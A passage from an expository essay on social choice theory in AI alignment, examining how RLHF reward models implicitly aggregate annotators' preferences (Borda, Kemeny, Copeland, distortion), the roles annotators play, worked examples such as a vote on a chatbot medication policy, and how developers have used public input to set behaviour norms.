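The result depends on strong assumptions. It requires that one person's gain be comparable with another's loss, which many economists doubt. It also assumes that voters' preferences are independent. Pivato cites evidence that people in the same community often want similar things, but he shows that the result still holds if these correlations are weak. The assumption about the mean and median matters most. If 60 per cent of a population would gain one unit from a policy and 40 per cent would lose four, the majority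 is wrong about total welfare, and a larger electorate makes this error more certain. Pivato therefore suggests first surveying a representative sample about how strongly people feel, and relying on majorities only if the assumption about the mean and median holds.

An earlier paper, *Statistical utilitarianism* (Pivato, 2013), concluded more broadly that in a large enough population with certain statistical regularities, Borda's rule, approval voting and every rule that elects Condorcet winners can often find an option with the highest total welfare, or close to it, even from very noisy data. This supports both Kemeny's rule and Borda's as estimators, but it doesn't show that total welfare is the right target. The minority in the last example, or a minority that loses every vote, might prefer a target that guarantees everyone a share.

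### Votes predicted by a model

Sometimes the votes are predictions of what people prefer. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a system for a charity that distributes donated food. Each donation has to go to one of several hundred organisations, and the people with a stake in the decision can't vote every time. The researchers therefore asked donors, recipients, volunteers and employees to make about a hundred choices each between two possible recipients, described by seven features such as distance and the date of the last donation. They used these choices to fit a model of each person's preferences. The system predicts how each person would rank all the organisations and applies a voting rule to the predicted rankings.

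The goal is to estimate the ranking that the rule would give on people's true preferences, using predicted rankings that contain errors. Kahng and colleagues assume that the errors follow Condorcet's noise model, except that each voter has her own true ranking. This is a more natural use of the model than Condorcet's own, because the learning program is designed to reproduce pairwise choices. In the food project, it predicted about 90 per cent of them correctly.

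They prove that Borda's rule is robust to these errors. If one option's average score is moderately higher than another's on the true rankings, the chance that Borda's rule reverses their order on the predicted rankings falls exponentially with the number of voters. They also prove that Kemeny's rule, and every other rule that follows the pairwise majorities whenever they form a ranking, can fail badly. For any level of noise, there are profiles with large majorities on every pair for which the rule almost certainly gives a different ranking on the predictions than on the true rankings.

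We can see why with three options. Suppose 55 per cent of a large population rank them *xyz* and 45 per cent rank them *yzx*. The model orders neighbouring options correctly 80 per cent of the time, and so orders a person's first and last options correctly about 91 per cent of the time. In the first group, *x* and *y* are neighbours, so a fifth of the predictions reverse them. In the second group they are at opposite ends, so only about 9 per cent of the predictions reverse them. The model therefore predicts that 48 per cent of people prefer *x* to *y*, when 55 per cent do. Kemeny's ranking is *xyz* on the true preferences and *yxz* on the predictions, while Borda's is *yxz* on both.

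The reversal happens because the model gets some pairs wrong more often than others. If it got every pair wrong equally often, all the leads would shrink in the same proportion and both rules would give the same rankings as before. When errors mostly affect neighbouring options, the predictions are better evidence about large gaps in a ranking than about small ones, and Borda's rule already gives large gaps more weight.

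Kahng and colleagues warn that their two results aren't directly comparable, because the rules measure one option's lead over another differently. In their simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, Borda's rule made no reversals when the true rankings were scattered around a single common ranking and the model ordered neighbouring options correctly at least 77 per cent of the time. The simulations covered only Borda's rule, so they don't show how often Kemeny's rule would fail on ordinary profiles.

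Borda's rule is robust in the sense that it gives the same answer on the predictions as it would on the true preferences. That is valuable if Borda's ranking is the target. If the charity had decided that Kemeny's rule was fairer, its target in the example would be *xyz*, and applying Borda's rule to the predictions would reliably miss it. The charity would do better to correct for the errors. If it knows the two groups' rankings and the model's accuracy, but not the groups' sizes, it can infer from a predicted share of 48 per cent for *x* over *y* that the first group makes up about 55 per cent of the population. Kemeny's rule then gives *xyz* again. Such corrections would be much harder with hundreds of options, which is a practical reason to choose a target that is easy to estimate.

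Their proofs also assume that errors for different voters are independent. If the seven features leave out something everyone cares about, such as whether a pantry has a working fridge, all the models may make the same mistake, and adding voters won't remove it.

The charity uses Borda's rule, partly because it is easy to explain. The system shows the average place that each of the four groups gave the recommended organisation. The groups' weights are part of the target, and the stakeholders chose those weights, so they made the fairness decision openly.

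### How a reward model ranks outputs

Developers of AI systems often combine people's preferences without making that decision openly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, human annotators compare pairs of outputs that a system gave for the same request. The developer uses their choices to fit a reward model, a function that scores outputs, and then trains the system to produce higher-scoring outputs.

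The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every output *y* has a score *r*(*y*), and that an annotator prefers *y* to *z* with probability σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The probability is one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as *r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*) grows. Like Young, the developer uses the maximum-likelihood estimate, which treats all the comparisons as evidence about a single set of true scores. If one annotator likes blunt answers and another likes gentle ones, the model treats their disagreement as noise.

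Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when people really disagree, this method's fitted scores rank the outputs by their Borda scores. This holds if the developer knows exactly what share of people prefer each output to each other one, and can give each output any score. Halpern and colleagues credit this form of the theorem to a 2009 paper by Anderson and colleagues, and trace the equation behind it to Ernst Zermelo's work on ranking players in tournaments.

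The proof is short. Let *P*(*y*, *z*) be the share of people who prefer *y* to *z*, and suppose the developer samples all pairs equally often. The logarithm of the likelihood is then proportional to the sum of *P*(*y*, *z*) log σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) over all ordered pairs. Its derivative with respect to *r*(*y*) is the sum, over all the other outputs *z*, of

*P*(*y*, *z*) − σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)).

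At the maximum this sum is zero, so *y*'s expected number of wins under the model equals its actual number, counting a 60 per cent share as 0.6 of a win. The actual number is *y*'s Borda score divided by the number of voters. Adding half a win to both sides, for *y*'s contest with itself, preserves the equality. The expected number is then *f*(*r*(*y*)), where *f*(*t*) is the sum of σ(*t* − *r*(*z*)) over all outputs *z*. The function *f* is the same for every output and always increases with *t*, so an output with more wins must have a higher score *r*.

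If the developer samples some outputs more often than others, the theorem still holds, but the Borda score gives more weight to contests against the more common outputs.

Suppose the annotators divide over three outputs in the same proportions as our thirteen voters, and the developer samples each pair equally often. If we set *c*'s score to 0, the best-fitting scores are 0.53 for *a* and 0.74 for *b*. The reward model therefore ranks the outputs *bac*, whereas Kemeny's rule ranks them *abc*.

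| Comparison | Actual share | Share according to the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| *a* over *b* | 62% | 45% |
| *b* over *c* | 85% | 68% |
| *a* over *c* | 46% | 63% |

The model's scores contradict two of the three majorities. More data wouldn't help, because these scores are already the best fit when the shares are known exactly. The error comes from assuming that each output has a single score. If that were true, a majority would always prefer the output with the higher score, and Kemeny's rule and Borda's would both rank the outputs by score, so the choice between the rules wouldn't matter.

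Halpern and colleagues report that many developers reduce the annotators' answers on each pair to a single label, the majority's choice, before fitting the model. This produces a third result, because the scores then follow Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. In our example, each output wins one contest and loses one, so all three get the same score. The clear preference for *b* over *c* counts no more than the nearly even split between *a* and *c*.

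Training can greatly increase the effect of these choices. The standard method ideally multiplies the original probability of each output by e^(β*r*), where β sets how strongly training favours high scores. If the system originally produced the three outputs equally often, it produces *b* 44 per cent of the time and *a* 35 per cent after training with a β of 1. With a β of 10, it produces *b* 89 per cent of the time and *a* 11 per cent, although 62 per cent of the annotators prefer *a* to *b*.

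A developer could adopt Borda's rule because it has good defences of its own. But a developer who fits a Bradley–Terry model because it is the standard way to estimate scores has chosen a compromise without defending it. An and Du (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that these methods can act as voting rules even when their designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences. The likelihood argument can't defend the compromise, because it shows only that the scores are the best estimate if people share one underlying scale, and in this example they don't.

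Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, separate estimating preferences from combining them. They argue that pooling everyone's comparisons avoids the question of how to combine preferences, and that learning each person's preferences separately leaves it unanswered. Their method assumes that each person's welfare is a weighted sum of known features of the system's choices. The designer can then state a target, such as maximizing total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group, and calculate which system comes closest to it. This makes the fairness decision explicit, but the result still depends on how accurately people's preferences are estimated.

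### Duplicate outputs and ignored agreement

Even a developer who wants Borda's ranking may not get it from a reward model, because a system can produce many versions of the same answer. Suppose the developer's sample contains *b* and two paraphrases of it, and annotators split evenly between the three versions. For every thirteen annotators, *a* now gets 6 votes against *c* and 8 against each version of *b*, for a score of 30. Each version of *b* gets 11 votes against *c*, 5 against *a* and 6.5 against each of the other two versions, for a score of 29. The reward model now ranks *a* first, although no annotator's preferences have changed. Its ranking depends on how many times the system rephrased one answer. Kemeny's rule puts *a* first with or without the paraphrases.

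Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives each output less weight when the sample contains many similar ones. If the three versions of *b* share the weight of one output, *b* is ahead of *a* again. Under some technical conditions, the weighting guarantees that adding a near-copy of an output hardly changes the other scores. But the developer has to decide how to measure similarity. Two medical answers that differ only by the word "not" have opposite meanings, yet a poor measure could count them as duplicates.

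A second problem arises because a real reward model can't give every output its own score. It calculates scores from features of the outputs, so that it can also score outputs no annotator has seen. A very crude model might use only length. Suppose annotators compare answers of 100, 200 and 1,000 words, and all of them rank the 1,000-word answer first, the 100-word answer second and the 200-word answer last. The best fit gives higher scores to longer answers, because this agrees with two of the three comparisons, and those two involve the biggest differences in length. The model therefore scores the 200-word answer above the 100-word one, even though every annotator prefers the 100-word answer.

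This violates unanimity, which both Kemeny's rule and Borda's satisfy. Adding features doesn't guarantee a fix. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem of Ge and colleagues about models whose scores are weighted sums of any number of features. For the Bradley–Terry method and a wide family of similar ones, there are always some features, outputs and annotators for which the fitted model reverses a unanimous preference. Later work extended the result to richer kinds of models. The theorem doesn't show how common such cases are, and complete agreement is rare among real annotators. Still, a developer can't appeal to the fairness of Borda's rule without checking whether the fitted model follows it.

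### What comparisons leave out about welfare

A developer might choose total welfare as the target, but comparisons don't always contain enough information to find it. Suppose each annotator's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model with her own scores, which measure her welfare. In one population, everyone slightly prefers output *y* to output *z*, by 0.41 units, so 60 per cent of the answers favour *y*. In another, three quarters of the people prefer *y* by 1.39 units and choose it 80 per cent of the time, while the remaining quarter prefer *z* by 10 units and practically always choose it. Again 60 per cent of the answers favour *y*, although *z* now gives more total welfare.

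If each person answers once, the developer can't tell these populations apart, however many people there are. Yet *y* gives 0.41 units more welfare per person than *z* in the first population, while *z* gives about 1.5 units more than *y* in the second. Halpern and colleagues point out that this ambiguity is unavoidable unless the probability of choosing an output increases linearly with the difference in welfare, which it doesn't in the Bradley–Terry model.

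A rule may still guarantee a result that isn't too far from the best. Researchers measure how far by distortion, which is the greatest possible total welfare divided by the welfare of the rule's choice, in the worst case that fits the data. Halpern and colleagues report bounds for people whose scores lie between 0 and 1 and whose answers follow the Bradley–Terry model with a precision of η. A high η means people nearly always choose the output they prefer. When η is large, the Borda winner's distortion is at least about η and at most proportional to η². No rule that uses one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below about η/2.

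These guarantees get worse as people answer more reliably, because errors contain information about strength of preference. People are more likely to make a mistake between two outputs they value almost equally. If they always chose the output they preferred, mild and strong preferences would produce the same answers. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) finds a similar pattern when voters submit whole rankings that depend noisily on their welfare. Under Borda's rule and Copeland's, distortion grows in proportion to the precision of the rankings but doesn't depend on the number of options.

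One method that achieves the best possible guarantee is a maximal lottery, which chooses an option at random. Its probabilities are set so that, on average, no other option or lottery would beat it in a majority vote. For our thirteen voters, it chooses *a* with probability 9/13, *c* with 3/13 and *b*, the option the reward model scores highest, with only 1/13. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always chooses it. The guarantee concerns only the worst case, so it doesn't show that the lottery would give these voters more welfare than *b* would.

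The developer can also collect better data. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons from each person can be enough, under certain assumptions, to identify the different kinds of people in a population and how many there are of each. Asking the same question twice would tell our two populations apart if people answered afresh each time, because 36 per cent of people in the first would choose *y* both times, compared with 48 per cent in the second. Real annotators might remember their first answer, so a developer would do better to ask each of them several different questions about the same preferences and record which answers came from the same person.

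## Which reading fits norms for AI behaviour

A developer who collects better comparisons still has to decide whether to treat the annotators' answers as judgements about which output is really better or as a way to give them a say in how the system behaves. The same choice arises when a developer asks people about a behaviour norm, a general rule for how an AI system should act in a class of situations. For example, the developer could ask whether a chatbot should tell people how much of a medicine they can safely take, or refuse and send them to a pharmacist.

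### Three roles for annotators

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators can have: extension, evidence and authority. When annotators extend the designers' judgement, they answer as they think the designers would, in cases the designers have no time to decide. When they supply evidence, their answers help the designers find out something that doesn't depend on what the designers think. When they have authority, their decision gives the designers a reason to act even if no answer is correct.

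The annotators' role matters most when the designers disagree with an answer. If annotators only extend the designers' judgement, the designers can overrule them freely. If the annotators' answers are good evidence, ignoring them is irrational. If the annotators have authority, overruling them is more like a government breaking its promise to follow a referendum.

Evidence can be about facts, such as whether a statement is true, or about the community's views, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. Coyne works out what each role implies for the design of the process.

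| Role | Whom to ask | What to ask | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to agree with the designers | Which output best fits company policy? | Compare them with the designers' answers | Usually one label per item |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | See whether annotators agree | Usually one label per item |
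| Evidence about preferences | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither of these checks | Keep the shares, such as 60 per cent |
| Authority | A random, representative sample of the public | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither of these checks | Whatever is fair, perhaps majority rule |

Evidence about facts fits the truth-tracking reading. Authority fits the preference-aggregation reading, with the added condition that the result binds the developer. Evidence about preferences is an estimate of what people want, like a city council's poll of its residents. Extension fits neither reading, because correctly predicting the designers' opinion doesn't show whether that opinion is right or fair. Agreement between annotators is also a weaker check on facts than the table suggests, because annotators who copied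 the same mistake will also agree.

Coyne thinks that extension and authority can't go together, because a developer who removes annotators for disagreeing with its staff destroys the independence that gives them authority. He thinks evidence and authority can be combined, and cites the philosopher David Estlund's comparison with juries. We have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to be right and because the court chose the jurors at random. This argument is close to Young's double defence of Kemeny's rule. Combining evidence and authority works only if the same people suit both purposes, and a random sample of the public may know little about medicine.

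Developers often leave the annotators' role unclear. In 2022, OpenAI told annotators to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that an annotator could apply company policy, her own standards or those of her community. The developer then pools answers to different questions, as happened when the ten residents ranked sites for a health centre. Coyne also warns that a company can present its annotators as independent while filtering them for agreement, and so seem less responsible for decisions it still controls.

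He therefore advises developers to split annotation into separate questions, each with its own pipeline. Clinicians could check doses, with their judgments treated as evidence about facts, and a representative sample could say what the community finds offensive. The company could choose a cheerful or neutral tone itself, because that is a matter of style in its own product. But he would give the public authority over whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Who won is a factual question, but he thinks refusing to answer it raises a question of democratic legitimacy.

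### A vote on a medication question

An invented example shows how much the role matters. People ask a chatbot how much of a common painkiller they can take in a day. Policy A is to state the dose with a warning, and policy B is to refuse and refer them to a pharmacist. Twenty clinicians and eighty lay people vote on the two policies. The clinicians favour A by 15 to 5 and the lay people favour B by 50 to 30, so B wins by 55 to 45 if every vote counts equally.

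Suppose the question was which policy does less harm. Each clinician has a competence of 0.8, each lay person has a competence of 0.55, and they all err independently. With log-odds weights, a clinician's vote counts about 6.9 times as much as a lay person's. The clinicians' lead of ten favours A by 4¹⁰, or about a million to 1, while the lay people's lead of twenty favours B by only about 55 to 1. If the two policies were equally likely to be the less harmful one before the vote, the odds are now about 19,000 to 1 in favour of A.

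If the question was instead which policy people want, nobody's vote should count for more because she knows more about medicine. B then wins, and it would win by more in a representative vote, because the panel has too many clinicians. If clinicians make up 1 per cent of the public, a clinician's ballot should count about one twenty-fifth as much as a lay person's, and B gets 62 per cent. Both readings therefore require unequal weights here, but this one gives a clinician's ballot less weight than a lay person's, while the other gives it more.

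Asking people which policies they could accept might give yet another result, since a person can accept both. If 25 of B's 55 supporters could also accept A, and only 5 of A's 45 supporters could also accept B, then 70 people could accept A and 60 could accept B.

The odds of 19,000 to 1 are far too high. If A is safer and each lay person has a competence of 0.55, a lay vote at least this favourable to B would have only about a 1 in 800 chance. The lay people may have shared a mistake, perhaps after reading the same news story about a chatbot's bad advice, or they may have answered a different question. The clinicians' votes may also be weaker evidence than they seem. If their competence is 0.6, the two groups' votes almost exactly cancel out. If they come from four medical schools whose graduates always vote alike, their 15 to 5 vote amounts to three schools against one. The clinicians'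 vote then favours A by only 16 to 1, and the two groups' votes together favour B by about 3.5 to 1.

As with the crime policies, even the question about harm involves values, because a voter has to decide how much untreated pain is as bad as one overdose.

### The case for truth-tracking

Some norms have effects we can check. With an ethics committee's approval, a developer could apply policy A to a random half of users and policy B to the rest, then compare how many in each half were poisoned or went without treatment. If A led to fewer poisonings, everyone who expected it to cause more was wrong, no matter how many people expected that.

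Moral realists, who think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, can extend this argument to norms whose effects don't settle whether they are right. If it is wrong for a chatbot to exploit a lonely user's feelings to keep her online, a vote in favour wouldn't make it right. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) contrasts such questions with mathematics, because there is often "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree". A realist can accept this, since a question may have a correct answer that people never agree on.

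If there are right answers, asking many people may help find them. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that input from diverse people should give more accurate feedback about questions of truth and make developers less likely to miss something important. Coyne adds that diversity can matter more than proportional representation for questions about harm, because people often know best how a decision would hurt someone in their position.

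But even if a moral question has a right answer, voters may not be good at finding it. The jury theorem requires them to do better than chance, and we have no list of past moral questions with agreed answers to test them on. Majorities in many societies once accepted slavery, and asking more people would have made the error more certain. Annotators who grew up in the same culture may also share its blind spots, in which case their judgements aren't independent.

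A realist can reply that the same doubts apply to the designers, so those doubts are no reason to let a few employees decide instead. That is a good argument for consulting widely, but it doesn't show that the majority's answer is probably correct.

### The case for preference aggregation

Informed people who argue in good faith still disagree about whether a chatbot should write a partisan speech or joke about religion. The developer can't wait for them to agree, because the chatbot has to respond to such requests in the meantime. Its behaviour affects people who have no say in the company, and they can reasonably object if a few employees impose a norm on them, even a correct one. On this view, the people affected have the same claim to an equal say as voters in an election.

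Coyne argues that hired annotators have this kind of authority only if they are a random or representative group and, normally, only if the developer has agreed to let them decide. They are then like a small legislature, and the developer has a reason to follow even the decisions it thinks are wrong.

But preferences depend on beliefs about facts, and those beliefs can be wrong. Suppose all fifty lay people who voted for B want to minimise harm, and prefer B only because they think nobody reads warnings. If most users do read them, adopting B causes more of the harm these voters wanted to avoid.

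A defender of aggregation can answer that the developer should inform people before they vote. This is sensible, but the developer then has to decide which information is reliable, which is a question of truth. So aggregation often needs some truth-tracking first.

People may also not need a single compromise. OpenAI has a small set of hard rules that users can't override, mostly against serious harm, and a larger set of defaults that they can change. A vote on tone would settle only the default. Conitzer and colleagues discuss going further by building separate systems for groups that disagree, as diners who can't agree might go to different restaurants. They warn that this could divide people unnecessarily and that the systems might come into conflict. Separate systems also don't help with norms that protect third parties, because using a different chatbot doesn't protect someone from being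 defamed with the help of another person's.

### Whether every annotator should count equally

Conitzer and colleagues question whether anonymity should apply to human feedback on AI systems. A developer might want to give more weight to experienced or highly rated annotators, and less to those who have influenced one another. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether democratic norms for voting carry over to AI.

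Which reading fits depends on why the developer is consulting people. The developer gives three reasons for consulting widely: it should make the system fairer, make feedback on factual questions more accurate, and lead more people to accept the result. Accuracy can justify unequal votes, as it did for the central bank's board, whereas fairness supports equal ones. Public acceptance could support either, since people may want clinicians to decide about doses and still expect an equal say about political content.

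Anonymity also protects only the people who get a vote. Conitzer and colleagues note that developers have recruited annotators through online marketplaces such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. If a developer counts these contractors' answers equally, most of the people its system affects still have no say. The paper instead starts with everyone the system will affect, including small children and animals, who might need others to represent them. For a developer that wants to be fair, choosing the right people to ask may matter more than counting their answers equally.

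Conitzer and colleagues suggest that ethical principles could also serve as voters, each ranking the possible outputs. Anonymity would then require giving honesty and brevity equal weight. Nobody is wronged if honesty counts for more, so the moral case for anonymity doesn't apply.

### What it means when annotators disagree

Standard reward-model training treats disagreement between annotators as noise. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, trace this habit to early language-processing tasks, such as labelling parts of speech, where researchers assumed a single correct answer. They cite a study of two preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on more than 30 per cent of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were purely errors.

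Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should preserve disagreement as an end in itself. They want datasets to include each annotator's answers. Where only one decision is possible, they suggest recording the opposing views, as courts publish dissenting opinions. This would help an outvoted group challenge a norm later. But disagreement about the maximum dose of a painkiller doesn't seem valuable for its own sake.

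Experts may disagree because they have different values or priorities. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot answers about mental health on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute training session. The reliability of a single psychiatrist's ratings was between 0.09 and 0.30, depending on the scale. Perfect agreement would be 1, and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers involving hallucinations, suicide and self-harm.

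Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists had different standards. One gave high marks for respecting professional boundaries only if the chatbot said it was an AI and not a professional, and gave 92 per cent of the answers a 2 out of 5. Another was satisfied if the chatbot didn't claim to offer therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings produces a standard that none of the experts holds.

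Some of this disagreement would matter less if the psychiatrists had compared answers instead of scoring them, because a strict rater and a lenient one can still put two answers in the same order. Three psychiatrists are also too few to show how common such differences are. But the study gives us reason to doubt that all twenty clinicians in our medication vote have a competence of 0.8. If they have different standards for what a chatbot should do, they aren't all estimating the same answer. They also can't assume that refusing is safe, since a refusal can leave someone in a crisis without help.

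People who look at the same evidence may also draw the line in different places. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) uses a dataset of social media posts, each labelled by three people as hate speech, offensive or normal. In 43 per cent of the test posts on which they disagreed, the annotators split only between hate speech and offensive. Annotators who chose different labels for these posts often highlighted the same words as their reason. This looks more like a difference in thresholds than a failure to read the post, though two careless readers might also highlight the same slur. Muhumuza and colleagues accept that three annotators per post are too few to rule out noise.

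Sometimes the disagreement comes from forcing people to choose one answer. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians which of three answers to a question they found acceptable, with three people judging each of 107 questions. For example, a chatbot could date the country's independence to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. For 79 per cent of the questions, at least two answers had majority support, so choosing a single winner would discard at least one answer that most of the judges accepted.

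The 79 per cent figure isn't evidence of a hidden consensus on particular answers. Participants accepted 65 per cent of all the answers, and if they had done so at random, about 80 per cent of the questions would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The result does show that people often accept more than one answer.

A more basic problem for both readings is that some annotators may have no view to report. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that one annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request worded differently. Others may form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, or understand "helpful" differently from the developer.

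An answer no better than a coin toss is useless as evidence, and it doesn't express a preference that a fair rule should respect. But removing inconsistent annotators can change the result. When Ghafouri and colleagues did this in one dataset, the majority judgement of harmfulness changed for 18.6 per cent of requests. The more consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average.

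The stricter ratings aren't necessarily more accurate. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 will look consistent because her scores have little room to vary, so the filter may partly select for strictness. On the preference-aggregation reading, the filter also takes votes away from people who may still have to live with the result. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether people have "true" values that such corrections could recover, and warn that a developer could abuse the corrections to remove inconvenient feedback. Asking people again, with clearer wording and the option of having no opinion, before excluding them would be safer.

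### How developers have used people's input

Developers' documents imply different readings. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences" when they trained the InstructGPT models in 2022, and according to Coyne they favoured annotators who agreed with them at least 75 per cent of the time. This extends the researchers' own preferences, so it is neither an attempt to find an independent truth nor a compromise among the public.

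In 2022, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let its annotators decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. It didn't filter them by agreement, and it hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. Coyne classes this as evidence, which fits the truth-tracking reading. But letting each person choose her own standard is a poor way to estimate the answer to one question.

Anthropic's researchers also developed Constitutional AI, in which an AI model compares outputs using a written list of principles. Coyne regards the choice of principles as extension when the designers make it. In a later version, Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group chooses the principles, which is closer to preference aggregation. The group has authority if it is representative and the developer agrees to follow its choices.

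OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reports changes to the document based partly on outside feedback, and describes pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a further study with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. For each prompt, participants ranked four answers by their own preference. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. The largest differences concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

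Researchers and AI models turned these differences into proposed changes. OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally, then adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. It also considered risks that participants couldn't see in a single prompt, such as large-scale political manipulation.

The ballots in this study expressed preferences, but OpenAI used them as evidence and kept the authority to decide. The study was therefore more like an opinion poll than an election. OpenAI lists legitimacy among the study's limitations and says it didn't check the final proposals with the participants. The 80 per cent average doesn't show whether the same people disagreed with the Model Spec each time, which would matter if they were a lasting minority.

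OpenAI adds that it is less likely to adopt changes to rules that rank higher in its hierarchy of instructions. The public therefore has the least influence over the rules that users can't override. Limiting public influence may be reasonable for rules against helping to build weapons, where expert evidence matters most, but those rules also restrict everyone. In 2026, OpenAI said that any employee could propose changes to the Model Spec and that staff from across the company approved them, with public feedback as one of several inputs.

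### Sorting norms by kind, and who does the sorting

Coyne's advice to match the process to the kind of question is sound, but few norms involve only one kind. In the medication example, the safe dose is a fact that the developer can look up. The effects of answering and refusing are also facts, though uncertain ones, and clinicians' estimates of them deserve extra weight. How to balance overdoses against untreated pain is a question of values, which a representative group should decide. The company can choose the tone of the warning. Sorting the questions within a norm is therefore better than putting the whole norm into one category.

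Voting on claims separately can conflict with what people want overall. Suppose three panellists agree that the chatbot should answer only if its doses are reliable and people heed warnings. One accepts both claims, one accepts only the first, and one accepts only the second. Each claim wins by two to one, yet only one panellist thinks the chatbot should answer. A group that wants the truth may still have good reason to vote on the claims separately, to make better use of what each person knows. But the result is harder to present as a fair compromise when two of the three oppose it.

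Sorting questions this way also gives power to whoever does it. A developer can call a question factual and choose the experts, or call it a matter of style and decide alone. It can also hand an awkward question to the public to avoid blame. Some people would reject Coyne's classification of the 2020 election question, because they think a chatbot should state a well-established fact whatever the public prefers.

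A representative panel could do the sorting instead, but someone would have to choose the panel and its voting rule. Adding more votes wouldn't remove this problem, because each vote needs rules that someone has already set. The developer could make its classification easier to challenge by publishing it with reasons before collecting any answers, letting outsiders object, and sending disputed cases to a panel whose decisions it has promised to follow. It could also publish the result under each reading. If clinicians and the public both favour policy A, the classification makes little difference. If they disagree, as in our example, the developer should have to explain why it treated the vote as a question about harm or about what people want.
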